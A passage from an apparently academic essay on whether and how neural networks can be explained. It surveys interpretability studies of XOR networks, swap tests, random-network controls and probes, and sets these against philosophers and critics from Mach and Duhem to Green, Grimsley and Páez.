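These networks give the same outputs, but silencing h2 distinguishes them. The comparing network then gets only the input 0, 1 wrong, while the counting network gets only 1, 1 wrong. This single experiment refutes the claim that h2's role in the comparing network is to turn the output off when both inputs are on. Choosing an explanation is harder when several match both the outputs and the experimental results.

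### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. They use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation if it is the only one that passes. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, so that the network was small enough for a computer to try every combination of its parts. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

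One search started with the network's parts. The researchers removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR on their own. They then looked for ways to give each unit a logical role, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. The other search started with two algorithms for XOR and used swaps between runs to look for units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms passed every swap, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

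When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with parts, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

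These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In one network whose explanations the researchers list, two of the algorithms differ only in what they call on and off. One describes a pair of units as detecting "not both inputs" and "at least one input", and the other as detecting "both inputs" and "neither input". Two interpretations of a circuit agree about all four hidden units and differ only about what the output unit would do if two of those units were off together, which no input causes. Forcing both units off would show which interpretation is right about the output. Other disagreements are more serious. In the same network, the step that detects "at least one input" fits either of two units, so an engineer who wanted to disable that step wouldn't know which unit to change.

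### When the mapping does the work

A swap test needs a map that specifies which activations stand for which step of the algorithm. In the simplest case, the map pairs each step with one unit. It can also pair steps with directions in the space of activations, or with something more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, and passes every swap. Their proof makes five assumptions:

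1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, which is true of texts and digital images.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some set of activations produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

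An algorithm can pass every swap because of how we write the map, even if the layer doesn't compute the algorithm's intermediate values. Suppose a layer only copies x1 and x2, and later layers compute XOR. No unit in this layer detects "at least one" or "both", but we can write the map as a table that lists whether each is true for every pair of copied values. We can then use the table in reverse to choose activations for a swap. If a swap requires "at least one" to be true and "both" to be false, we look up activations that make the later layers output 1. If it requires both to be true, we look up activations that make them output 0. The counting algorithm then passes every swap, although the detection happens in the table rather than in the layer. We could write another table that makes the comparing algorithm pass as well.

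The trick only works if a layer keeps all the information about the input. In the comparing network, both hidden units are off for 0, 0 and also for 1, 1, so no table could recover whether both inputs were on. Most large networks don't lose information this way, so the trick isn't ruled out for them. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps its inputs distinct in every layer, if we ignore rounding.

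They also tested how well researchers can find such maps in practice. One network had to detect when either both of two pairs of items matched or neither did. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, an algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third, which could suggest that the checking happens early. With flexible nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the checking happens. Even in an untrained network, the most flexible map made the right prediction for more than 80% of swaps.

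The results were more extreme for language models, which had to read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something away, and name the person who receives it. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Flexible maps could still match an algorithm for the task to the models that failed, and the match was perfect for untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The maps were trained on examples of swaps, and a map with enough capacity can learn to supply the answer itself.

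Researchers who use a simple map can miss a mechanism that the network stores in a complicated form, but if they use a complicated map, they can find a mechanism that isn't there.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to fit by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. For example, sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

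The obvious safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on random networks of the same design. If k out of n random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). A small p-value means that a random network would rarely do so well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

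*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. The researchers trained probes on BERT, a language model from Google, to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random versions of the model at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random versions.

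BERT does have information about sentiment and grammar, but much of it is already in the words and survives random layers. Researchers had also found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model, possibly because the model computes a map of the world. A third experiment tested this kind of result on a Pythia model. The list of numbers that stands for each token at the start already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers kept slightly more than the random ones, and clearly more by the end. Training those layers therefore added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

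Controls of this kind can expose a method that finds mechanisms everywhere. They can't choose between two explanations of a network that really has learned its task, such as the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first specify which questions the explanation should answer about the network, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure mistakes. An explanation e then has an average error

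L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers would look for the explanation with the smallest error, repeat the analysis with different data and random seeds to see how much the result varies, and report every explanation that ties for the best. At present, they often report only the one their method happened to find.

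### Asking the network more questions

The proposal gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is on if A or B is on. We can try to explain the output with a circuit that contains only A, only B, or both. If we switch off everything outside the circuit, all three reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out only the circuit with both units. A and B are interchangeable, so any rule that treats them alike must leave the other two circuits tied.

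Now we set X to 0 and force A to 1. The network's output turns on, but it would stay off if the circuit with only B were correct. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. As long as some explanation passes every test, adding tests can only reduce the number that do.

In this example, we knew which interventions to try. A large network may have backup pathways that operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Trying more interventions may not help with flexible maps either, because a map that is flexible enough can learn to pass the new tests too.

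A natural response is therefore to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. Some evidence supports this choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, but reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a step of an algorithm that way. Sutter and colleagues also found that the match achieved by linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-weight model's skill. They considered this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

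Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features to imitate a step that the network doesn't have. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that could only rotate the activations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but more general linear maps made such false pathways more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each step takes place. There can also be more than one valid map between a given network and algorithm, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

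A better check is whether a map works on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for the sentence task on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. But the same maps had done perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. So holding back some of the data isn't enough, and the test has to change something that a memorising map would depend on.

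### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one that explains the most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want to make such choices systematic for neural networks. They begin with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both seemingly valid. They argue that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own taste.

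They take their criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science, including Hempel's, and define most of them mathematically. One criterion, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. For example, if an explanation gives each of two outputs a probability of 0.5 and implies that they always occur together, the probability of both occurring is 0.5. If the outputs were independent, it would be 0.25. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the explanation scores one bit for co-explanation.

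Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues most important when choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts observations that nobody used in constructing it. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it don't raise the score log P(data | E) − k(E), where P is the probability E assigns to the data and k measures how complex E is. This criterion penalises explanations that researchers can keep patching whenever a new result contradicts them.

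We can apply these virtues to the two programs for the counting network from the discussion of swaps, "A and not B" and "A and B differ". Both fit the four inputs equally well, and which is simpler depends on the vocabulary. If our language has only "and", "or" and "not", "A and not B" is simpler, because we would have to write "A and B differ" as "A and not B, or B and not A". If "differ" is also a basic operation, "A and B differ" is simpler, because it needs one operation instead of two. Fruitfulness clearly favours "A and not B", because only that program correctly predicts what happens when we force h2 on while h1 is off.

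We also don't know how reliably simplicity indicates truth when training has produced the mechanism. Halfway through training, the network that Nanda and colleagues taught to add on a clock face contained both memorised answers and the beginnings of the circular mechanism. The simplest explanation at that stage would have left out one of them. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

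### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can go wrong even before they compare rival mechanisms, by claiming more than an experiment supports. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to describe where this happens. They propose five principles and warn that every result depends partly on how it is measured. For example, activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers alter the input and score the output.

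The first principle is to treat the choice of which parts to study as a hypothesis. Finding an interesting single unit doesn't show that the network organises the computation in single units. The second principle is to distinguish information that is present in the network from information the network uses. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people will categorise it.

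The third principle concerns what a part does. When neuroscientists briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds stop singing at once, but if they destroy the region, the birds soon recover. The sudden silencing disrupted other circuits, so researchers couldn't tell from its effect what the region itself contributes. In neural networks, later components can also partly make up for attention heads that researchers switch off. The two XOR networks show why it matters to predict the exact effect. Silencing h2 causes one error in each network, so counting errors shows only that h2 matters. To find out what h2 does, we have to look at which input each network gets wrong.

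The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another, which we can't learn just from knowing what each part does. In one experiment, mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. So each side can maintain the plan and restore it on the other, which studying either side alone would not have shown.

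The last principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and network sizes, and then reconsider the choice of parts. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different individual features, but the regions of activation space those features occupy can be much more stable. The regions may then be better candidates for parts of a mechanism.

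Hu and colleagues' principles are more useful for interpreting a single result than for choosing between rival explanations. A successful probe supports a claim about what information is present, but claims about use, role or organisation need further experiments. Hu and colleagues don't offer a procedure for eliminating all rivals, and their principles alone would not decide between two explanations that had passed every test so far.

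### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Philosophers say evidence underdetermines theories when it fits several incompatible ones. Méloux and colleagues compare their results with a standard example from physics. Lagrangian mechanics describes a moving system by its positions and velocities, while Hamiltonian mechanics uses positions and momenta. The two always make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them, and physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. Choosing whether to describe a unit as detecting "both" or "not both" is similar.

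The counting and comparing explanations, by contrast, make different predictions about what happens when we silence h2. Researchers who study networks are much better placed than most scientists to test such predictions, because they can set any activation to any value, run the same input as often as they like and build random controls. Some of the underdetermination that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore reflect which experiments researchers have tried so far.

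Flexible maps raise a problem like one the physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. A swap test likewise checks an algorithm and a map together. If it succeeds, we need separate reasons to trust the map before we can conclude that the network, rather than the map, carries out the algorithm.

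Some researchers reply that we don't need a single explanation, only ones that serve our purposes. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and illustrate it with a dispute over a method that searches for meaningful directions in activations. Critics showed that changing the activations along such a direction can switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Both can be right, since the critics wanted to know how the network normally works and the defenders wanted to influence it.

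*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly holds that a network has no single correct explanation independent of anyone's purpose. It also holds that once researchers have fixed their questions and their measure of error, how well an explanation answers those questions is a matter of fact. This limits which explanations they can choose. In the example with two copies of X, "A carries the signal" predicts every output correctly, which is good enough for someone who only wants to forecast the outputs. But an engineer who relies on it to turn the output off will disable A, and the output will still come on.

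## What do sceptics about explanation deny, and how do they differ from positivists and mechanists?

When several explanations of a network pass every test so far, a mechanist looks for another test, while a sceptic may think the search for an explanation is misguided. Some sceptics believe that no science explains anything, whether planets or networks, if explaining means more than describing and predicting. Others think that science explains planets but can't explain deep networks, which have many hidden layers. A good argument against one of these views may not count against the other.

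### Mach and Duhem on description

Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, thought of theories as a way to save effort. In *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, he writes that the human mind has every reason to be economical, because it is a small part of the world and can never hope to exhaust it. One of his examples was refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. Instead of memorising the path of every ray, we only need to remember that the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is about 1.33, with both angles measured from the vertical. A ray that arrives at 30 degrees continues at 22, and one at 60 continues at 41. For Mach, the rule is a compact table of such cases and doesn't reveal why light bends.

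The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach* connects this view of laws as organised summaries of experience with Mach's criticism of atoms and of traditional causal explanation. In a passage that the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, Mach recalls being encouraged when the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff declared in 1874 that the task of mechanics was to describe motions completely and as simply as possible.

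A follower of Mach could accept much of what researchers have found out about networks. "The output is on when exactly one input is on" sums up the XOR network's four cases, and "it adds modulo 113" sums up 12,769 cases for the network that adds on a clock face. The follower could also accept features as shorthand for activations, since a direction in activation space is a weighted sum of numbers that anyone with access can record. *Ernst Mach Dan Ekonomi Pikiran* notes that Mach rejected the hypothetical entities that scientists ordinarily posit, but a feature is less hypothetical than an atom was in his day. The follower would resist only the further claim that the feature causes the output.

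The history of atoms counts against Mach. In the early 20th century, physicists estimated the number of molecules in a given amount of matter using several unrelated methods, such as studying the jiggling of tiny grains in water and measuring radioactivity, and the results roughly agreed. That would be a strange coincidence if molecules were only a convenient way to summarise observations. Mach may still be right that every law saves effort, but a theory about hidden parts can also lead scientists to facts that nobody had yet observed.

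The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* quotes the French physicist as saying that he began his studies as "a convinced partisan of mechanism". By 1906 he denied that a physical theory is an explanation. He defined it as a system of mathematical statements that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He took explaining to mean uncovering the reality behind the appearances. He thought physicists would have to agree on metaphysics first, and he saw no prospect of agreement.

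On Duhem's account, physicists assign symbols to measurable properties, choose hypotheses that connect the symbols, and work out the consequences. According to *Duhem, Pierre Maurice Marie (1861–1916)*, an encyclopedia entry, convenience and consistency guide this work, and physicists do not try to represent the real relations between the properties. They then use their methods of measurement to translate some of the consequences back into claims about bodies. The theory is good if these claims fit the experiments.

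Duhem also argued from history (Liston, 2017, *Duhem*). Descartes explained refraction by a pressure that passes through a medium, Newton by particles of light, and later physicists by waves. The explanations changed, but the rule about sines stayed. Duhem concluded that the descriptive part of a theory is the part that lasts. He thought this part was more than convenient, and hoped that good theories would approach a "natural classification", which groups phenomena as they are really related, much as a biologist's classification can reflect descent.

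Research on modular addition has a similar history on a small scale. Researchers described the Clock, then the Pizza, then an algorithm that the two share, while agreeing throughout that the networks use a few frequencies. Unlike rival systems of metaphysics, the Clock and the Pizza imply different results for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so researchers can test which one a network uses. Duhem's argument is strong against explanations that make no difference to any experiment, but most proposed mechanisms can be tested by experiment.

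### How Hempel kept the word

Like Mach, many early positivists regarded causes and explanations as leftovers from metaphysics and wanted science to stick to what people can observe. Hempel belonged to the same tradition, but he kept the word "explanation" and changed what it required. A DN explanation doesn't need essences, a reality behind the appearances, or even causes.

Mach could therefore accept nearly any DN explanation and call it a description. For example, we can derive an outgoing angle of 22 degrees from the rule about sines and an incoming angle of 30 degrees. Hempel would say that this explains why the ray left at 22 degrees, provided that the rule is a law, while Mach would say that we have looked up an entry in a compact table.

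Mach and Hempel disagree partly about the word "explanation", but Hempel also had to tell laws from accidents, and Mach's principle of economy gives no way to do that. A compact summary of an accident saves as much effort as a compact summary of a law, so economy alone gives no reason to prefer the rule about sines to the rule that every apple in the basket is red. Hempel never found a fully satisfactory way to make the distinction.

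Because Hempel's account leaves out causes, it also seems to let the length of a shadow explain the height of a flagpole. Mechanists bring causes back, so they are further from Mach than Hempel was. They think there is a fact about which parts of a network produced an output, beyond any rule we could have used to predict it.

### Van Fraassen's why-questions

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave scepticism about explanation a more careful form. He held that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. A physicist can accept the theory of electrons as empirically adequate and use it every day while remaining neutral about whether electrons exist. On his view, people use science to explain things, but explanation is not an extra goal of science itself. He also denied that a theory's ability to explain a lot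 is an additional reason to believe it.

For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact we ask about, the contrast class is the set of alternatives we have in mind, and the relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. The same words can express different questions, depending on who asks them and when.

We can give three true answers to the question of why the hand-made XOR network gives 0 for the input (1, 1), and which one explains the output depends on what we want to know. If we want to know why it gives 0 here but 1 for (1, 0), the answer is that x2 is also on. If we want to know why it gives 0 when a network that computes "or" gives 1 for the same input, the answer is that h2 connects to the output with a weight of −1. If we want to know where the weights came from, the answer is that a person chose them.

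Van Fraassen used this idea to reinterpret the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain spot at a certain hour. Van Fraassen suggested that in this context the shadow's length does explain the tower's height. Someone who thinks explanations must cite causes can reply that the builder's plan explains the height, since the tower would be just as high if clouds had always covered the sun.

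Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection in 1987. If any relation can serve as the relevance relation, any truth can answer any why-question. An astrologer could choose a context in which the planets' positions at a man's birth are relevant to the date of his death, and van Fraassen would have no ground for excluding her answer. He needs to limit relevance, and an obvious way is to require that the answer cite something on which the topic really depends. This requirement brings him close to the interventionists. He is still right that somebody has to choose the contrast, and the weights of a network don't contain that choice.

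Van Fraassen's distinction between observable and unobservable things is also hard to apply to neural networks. Nobody can see an activation with the naked eye, but researchers can print it out, and they know exactly how the program computed it. Van Fraassen could accept "this unit detects curves" as a statement about which images turn the unit on and what happens when somebody turns it off. He would remain neutral about any further claim, though a mechanist might well doubt that there is one.

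### Wittgenstein and order out of chaos

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that processes in the brain could explain thought. In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of remarks, he finds it natural to suppose that no brain process corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off the brain. He assumes that an orderly system of impulses accompanies speech and writing, but asks why this order should continue further into the brain, and why it should not "proceed, so to speak, out of chaos".

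Wittgenstein compares this to a seed that always grows into the kind of plant it came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. We could learn what the seed will become only from its history. *Observações sobre a filosofia da mente de Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2018) quotes his remark that perhaps physiologists can't investigate some psychological phenomena because nothing physiological corresponds to them. He also asks why a man's nervous system must have stored anything for him to recognise someone he met years ago.

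Wittgenstein calls the assumption that thoughts must correspond to brain processes a prejudice in favour of psychophysical parallelism. According to *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973), he was rejecting the idea that thinking is any kind of process in the head, whether in the brain or in some nebulous mind. Neuroscientists have since trained decoders that produce text from people's brain activity while they speak. This doesn't refute him, because he assumed that the impulses behind speech were orderly.

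Wittgenstein was writing about brains, but trained networks are good for testing his suggestion because researchers can record everything in them. Taken literally, the comparison with the seed is false of networks. If we copy a network's weights into another program of the same design, the copy gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happened in training. For a chatbot, we also have to copy the random numbers that pick its words. The training history explains how the weights came about, but we don't need it to work out what the network will do.

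A weaker version of the suggestion is more plausible, namely that a network can have a capacity without a separate part for each thing we credit it with knowing. In the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues, for instance, the same few units helped with many facts. Someone who looked for the trace of one relative would have concluded that the network was chaotic.

We therefore need experiments to find out whether anything in a network corresponds to a given piece of knowledge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the swap with California showed that something did correspond to the step from Dallas to Texas. But Wittgenstein was right to warn against assuming in advance that every such description has a counterpart in the network.

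### What is unit 123 for?

Other sceptics accept that biologists explain heartbeats but doubt that anyone can do the same for a deep network. The computer scientist Edward Lee gave the simplest version of this doubt in a lecture described by TU Wien Informatics. He said that a network's operations are easy to explain, but that it is hard to explain why it reaches a particular conclusion, because the explanation would consist of quadrillions of elementary arithmetic operations, which don't help human reasoning. On the indefeasibility thesis, this objection is about understanding, not explanation. Some sceptics have arguments that don't depend on the length of the explanation.

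In the 1990s many psychologists used small neural networks, which they called connectionist models, to simulate memory, reading and other abilities. Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, asked what anyone learns about the mind from such a model when it works.

Green argues that each unobservable thing in a traditional theory has a specific role. Mendel never saw a gene, but he tied each gene in his theory to a trait. Psychologists who divided memory into a short-term and a long-term store could design experiments to interfere with one and not the other. A 1985 computer model of grammar had a rule called ATTACH-NOUN, without which it would have failed to attach nouns to noun phrases. But if somebody asks what justifies unit 123 in a connectionist network, Green thinks the answer is probably "No reason in particular," since the network would do about as well without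 it.

The success of a network with 326 units doesn't confirm that the mind uses 326 of anything, since 325 or 350 units might have done equally well. A modeller can claim only that some network of this general sort is responsible, but Green thinks that claim is too weak to have much scientific value because hardly any result could refute it. He also suspects that connectionist models succeed where others fail partly because they have so many adjustable parts.

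His best illustration is a historian who trains a network to simulate revolutions. The inputs describe the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas of the time, and the outputs are possible results, such as a revolution or a suppressed uprising. The historian calls the 72 hidden units in between "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". The simulation works very well, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions unless he can interpret what happens inside the network.

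Green considers two defences modellers could offer. They could claim that the units stand for neurons, but they would then have to build networks out of realistic neurons. Most units in their models excite some units and inhibit others, which few neurons in mammals do. Modellers could instead compare units to atoms, which physicists also posited in vast numbers before anyone knew much about them. Green answers that we know what atoms are and where to look for them, but nobody can say what the units of a cognitive model are units of.

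Green's critics replied within weeks. Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, pointed out that the problem arises only when a model spreads its representations over many hidden units. In a "localist" model, every unit stands for something definite, such as a letter or a word. The hand-made XOR network is localist. Grainger and Jacobs defend localist models well, but they concede Green's point about networks in which nobody decides what the hidden units will stand for, which are the networks that raise the problem of explanation.

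Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, disagreed with Green about where to find the theory. He thought that scientists put forward theories and models only help them do so, and that the theoretical terms name properties of the whole network rather than its units. His example is a model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words that look alike or have related meanings. David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the model's task, architecture and training procedure, and damaged the trained networks to see what errors they would make. The pattern of errors hardly depended on these details, but it did depend on the patterns of activity for word meanings having become stable attractors, which are patterns the network settles into when it starts from a similar one.

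Plaut and Shallice therefore didn't have to justify unit 123 or any other particular unit, just as a physicist who explains the pressure of a gas doesn't have to justify any particular molecule. Their claim about attractors could also have been refuted if some other variation had removed the attractors and left the errors unchanged.

Green demanded that removing a part cause a specific and predictable loss, and researchers can now meet that demand more directly. Silencing h2 in the counting XOR network causes such a loss, as does removing the key frequencies from the network that adds on a clock face. A frequency isn't a single unit, so the second result supports Goldsmith's view of where the theoretical terms are.

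Green can still insist that a working simulation isn't a theory until somebody has done this kind of analysis, and mechanists agree. But he was also asking about the human mind. A full account of how the historian's network tells revolutions from failed uprisings would explain the network, but the historian would need separate evidence that real revolutions happen for similar reasons.

### Can anyone operate on a single unit?

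Grimsley's *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* argues that deep networks currently have no scientific explanation. Grimsley begins with two attempts by computer scientists to explain them. In one, a network learned to play the video game Frogger while a second network gave reasons for its moves. The researchers had trained the second network on human players' comments about their own moves in similar situations. Its reasons sounded sensible but didn't describe what happened inside the first network. Grimsley adds that the second network also needed explaining.

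The other attempt used the weights in attention layers, which seem to show which parts of the input matter most, but these weights didn't explain the output. Jain and Wallace showed that, in a network that judged film reviews, they could shift the weights from a word like "waste" to a word like "was" without changing the review's score. Serrano and Smith deleted the attention weights that looked most important, and the output again stayed the same.

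Grimsley thinks that causal accounts of deep networks must fail in general. On Woodward's account, we find out whether C causes E through a surgical intervention, which changes C in such a way that E can change only through C. Grimsley argues that the units in a deep network are so numerous and so interconnected that nobody can separate the value of one from the values of the others. Without surgical interventions, we can't learn how the output would have differed if a part had been different, so we have no causal explanation.

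This is almost backwards, because surgical interventions are hard in a society or a brain but easy in a network. A researcher can set one activation to any value, leave the others in its layer unchanged, and run the later layers. The activation normally depends on many others, but the intervention breaks that dependence, just as holding h2 at 0 overrides whatever value x1 and x2 would have given it. The experiments on attention were also interventions, and they showed that a proposed explanation was wrong.

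Grimsley makes a stronger point when he writes that people couldn't take in a complete account of the causal relations among all the units. But a causal explanation doesn't have to be complete, any more than an explanation of a heartbeat has to cover every molecule. Grimsley's argument also relies on defining a non-interpretable system as one in which nobody can establish what depends on what. No causal account can explain such a system, but whether a given network is one is still an open question. Interventions do have difficulties, such as backup units and several explanations that pass the same tests, but these call for caution and don't justify giving up on causal explanation.

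He considers non-causal explanations more promising, but finds that they also fall short so far. Some explain a physical fact by mathematics. For example, no walk through old Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through a district, she uses one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the districts where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. All four of Königsberg's districts had an odd number.

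Grimsley doubts that this will work for a network that tells strawberries from bananas. The question is partly about how the fruits differ, and it isn't clear how the network's mathematics relates to that difference. He also considers explaining a network with a model, as scientists often explain other things. But the trained model is itself what we want to explain, and he can't see how it could also be the explanation.

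Some facts about networks do have explanations of the Königsberg kind. No network without hidden units can compute XOR, because the conditions on its weights contradict one another. This explains, without citing any particular cause, why every attempt to train one to do so fails. Oja's theorem even connects the mathematics with the world, since it derives what a unit comes to detect from the covariance of its data. Nobody has a theorem like that for photographs of fruit, and Grimsley's question about strawberries and bananas remains open. Mechanists try to answer it piece by piece, by finding which visible properties activate a feature.

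### Must an explanation be true?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez wants researchers to talk about understandable AI instead of explainable AI (XAI). He replies to Erasmus and colleagues that their claim is trivial if an explanation is simply whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If they mean that somebody can always state the explanation, he considers the claim false, because a scientific explanation has to be true and he thinks nobody can give a true one for a deep network.

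Like other critics of the DN account, Páez denies that a list of weights is a law. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well. He is right that the data don't single out one setting, but someone who has the model's file can simply read the weights. His argument works only for people without the file, such as a customer who can send inputs to a company's model and see just its outputs.

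Páez objects to mechanistic accounts. He argues that a network is mathematical, so its parts can be said to cause things only by analogy. But a network running on a computer is physical. When researchers silence a unit, they overwrite a number in the computer's memory, and this changes the output. Páez has a point about location, though. Mechanists who began with hearts and nerve cells could usually point to the part they meant, but a unit may occupy different circuits in the computer each time the program runs, so a mechanistic explanation has to identify it by its role in the computation.

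Páez is mainly concerned with what people can grasp, which is usually a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short decision tree that approximates the network. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the network completely would be equal to it, and then we wouldn't need the network. The XOR network is a counterexample. The rule that the output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1 matches the network on all four input pairs. We could use the rule instead of the network, but that doesn't make the rule false.

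Surrogates for large networks are inaccurate, but so are many explanations in physics. To explain why a gas pushes harder on its container when heated, physicists treat the molecules as points that don't attract one another. If every idealisation disqualified an explanation, physics would explain very little. We can also turn an inaccurate description into a true one by stating how inaccurate it is. The trained XOR network never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it is true that its output stays within about 0.12 of the value the rule gives for all four inputs.

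Páez accepts idealised models as a route to understanding, borrowing Catherine Elgin's phrase that a model can be "true enough", but he resists calling them explanations. His resistance has some basis. Physicists know why the ideal gas law works for a thin gas, because the molecules are far apart compared with their size, and they know in which direction the law will go wrong when the gas is compressed. With a decision tree that agrees with a neural network 95% of the time, researchers often can't say why it disagrees in the other 5%, or whether it reaches the same answers by similar steps.

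Páez treats understanding as a skill. A person who understands a system can tell what would happen if something were different, and can use, repair or exploit the system. He likes this definition because we can test it. In one study he cites, maps of the important regions of an image helped people very little in predicting what a network would do with new images. In another, people who saw general rules became better at identifying the factor that had decided a system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. People who saw only which change would have altered the advice did not improve at either task. Páez uses these results against methods that explain one case at a time, but they also raise a difficulty for him, since he takes the ability to predict as a sign of understanding and the rules didn't produce it.

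Erasmus and colleagues can reply that explanation and understanding are separate, so a long derivation can explain a network while a simpler surrogate helps people understand it. This preserves the claim that networks can be explained, but someone who wants to understand the truth about a network still has only a surrogate that isn't quite accurate, because the derivation is too long to grasp. The gap between the two accounts varies between networks. It is small for modular addition, where a few lines about circles and angles describe most of what the network does, but no comparably short and accurate account exists of a large language model.

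### One photograph and three stances

Suppose a network for detecting skin cancer labels a photograph of a mole as melanoma. The photograph also shows a ruler, which a doctor placed there because the mole looked suspicious. Why did the network give this label?

A positivist who follows Hempel will derive the label from the pixels and the weights, and the derivation can be surprisingly short. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a type of network in which each hidden unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 if it isn't. For any one photograph, the units that output 0 contribute nothing and the rest pass their totals along unchanged, so all the layers together are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 784 weights and one constant, however many layers there are.

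The formula is exact, but only for images that leave the same units on. Here is a version with two pixels:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

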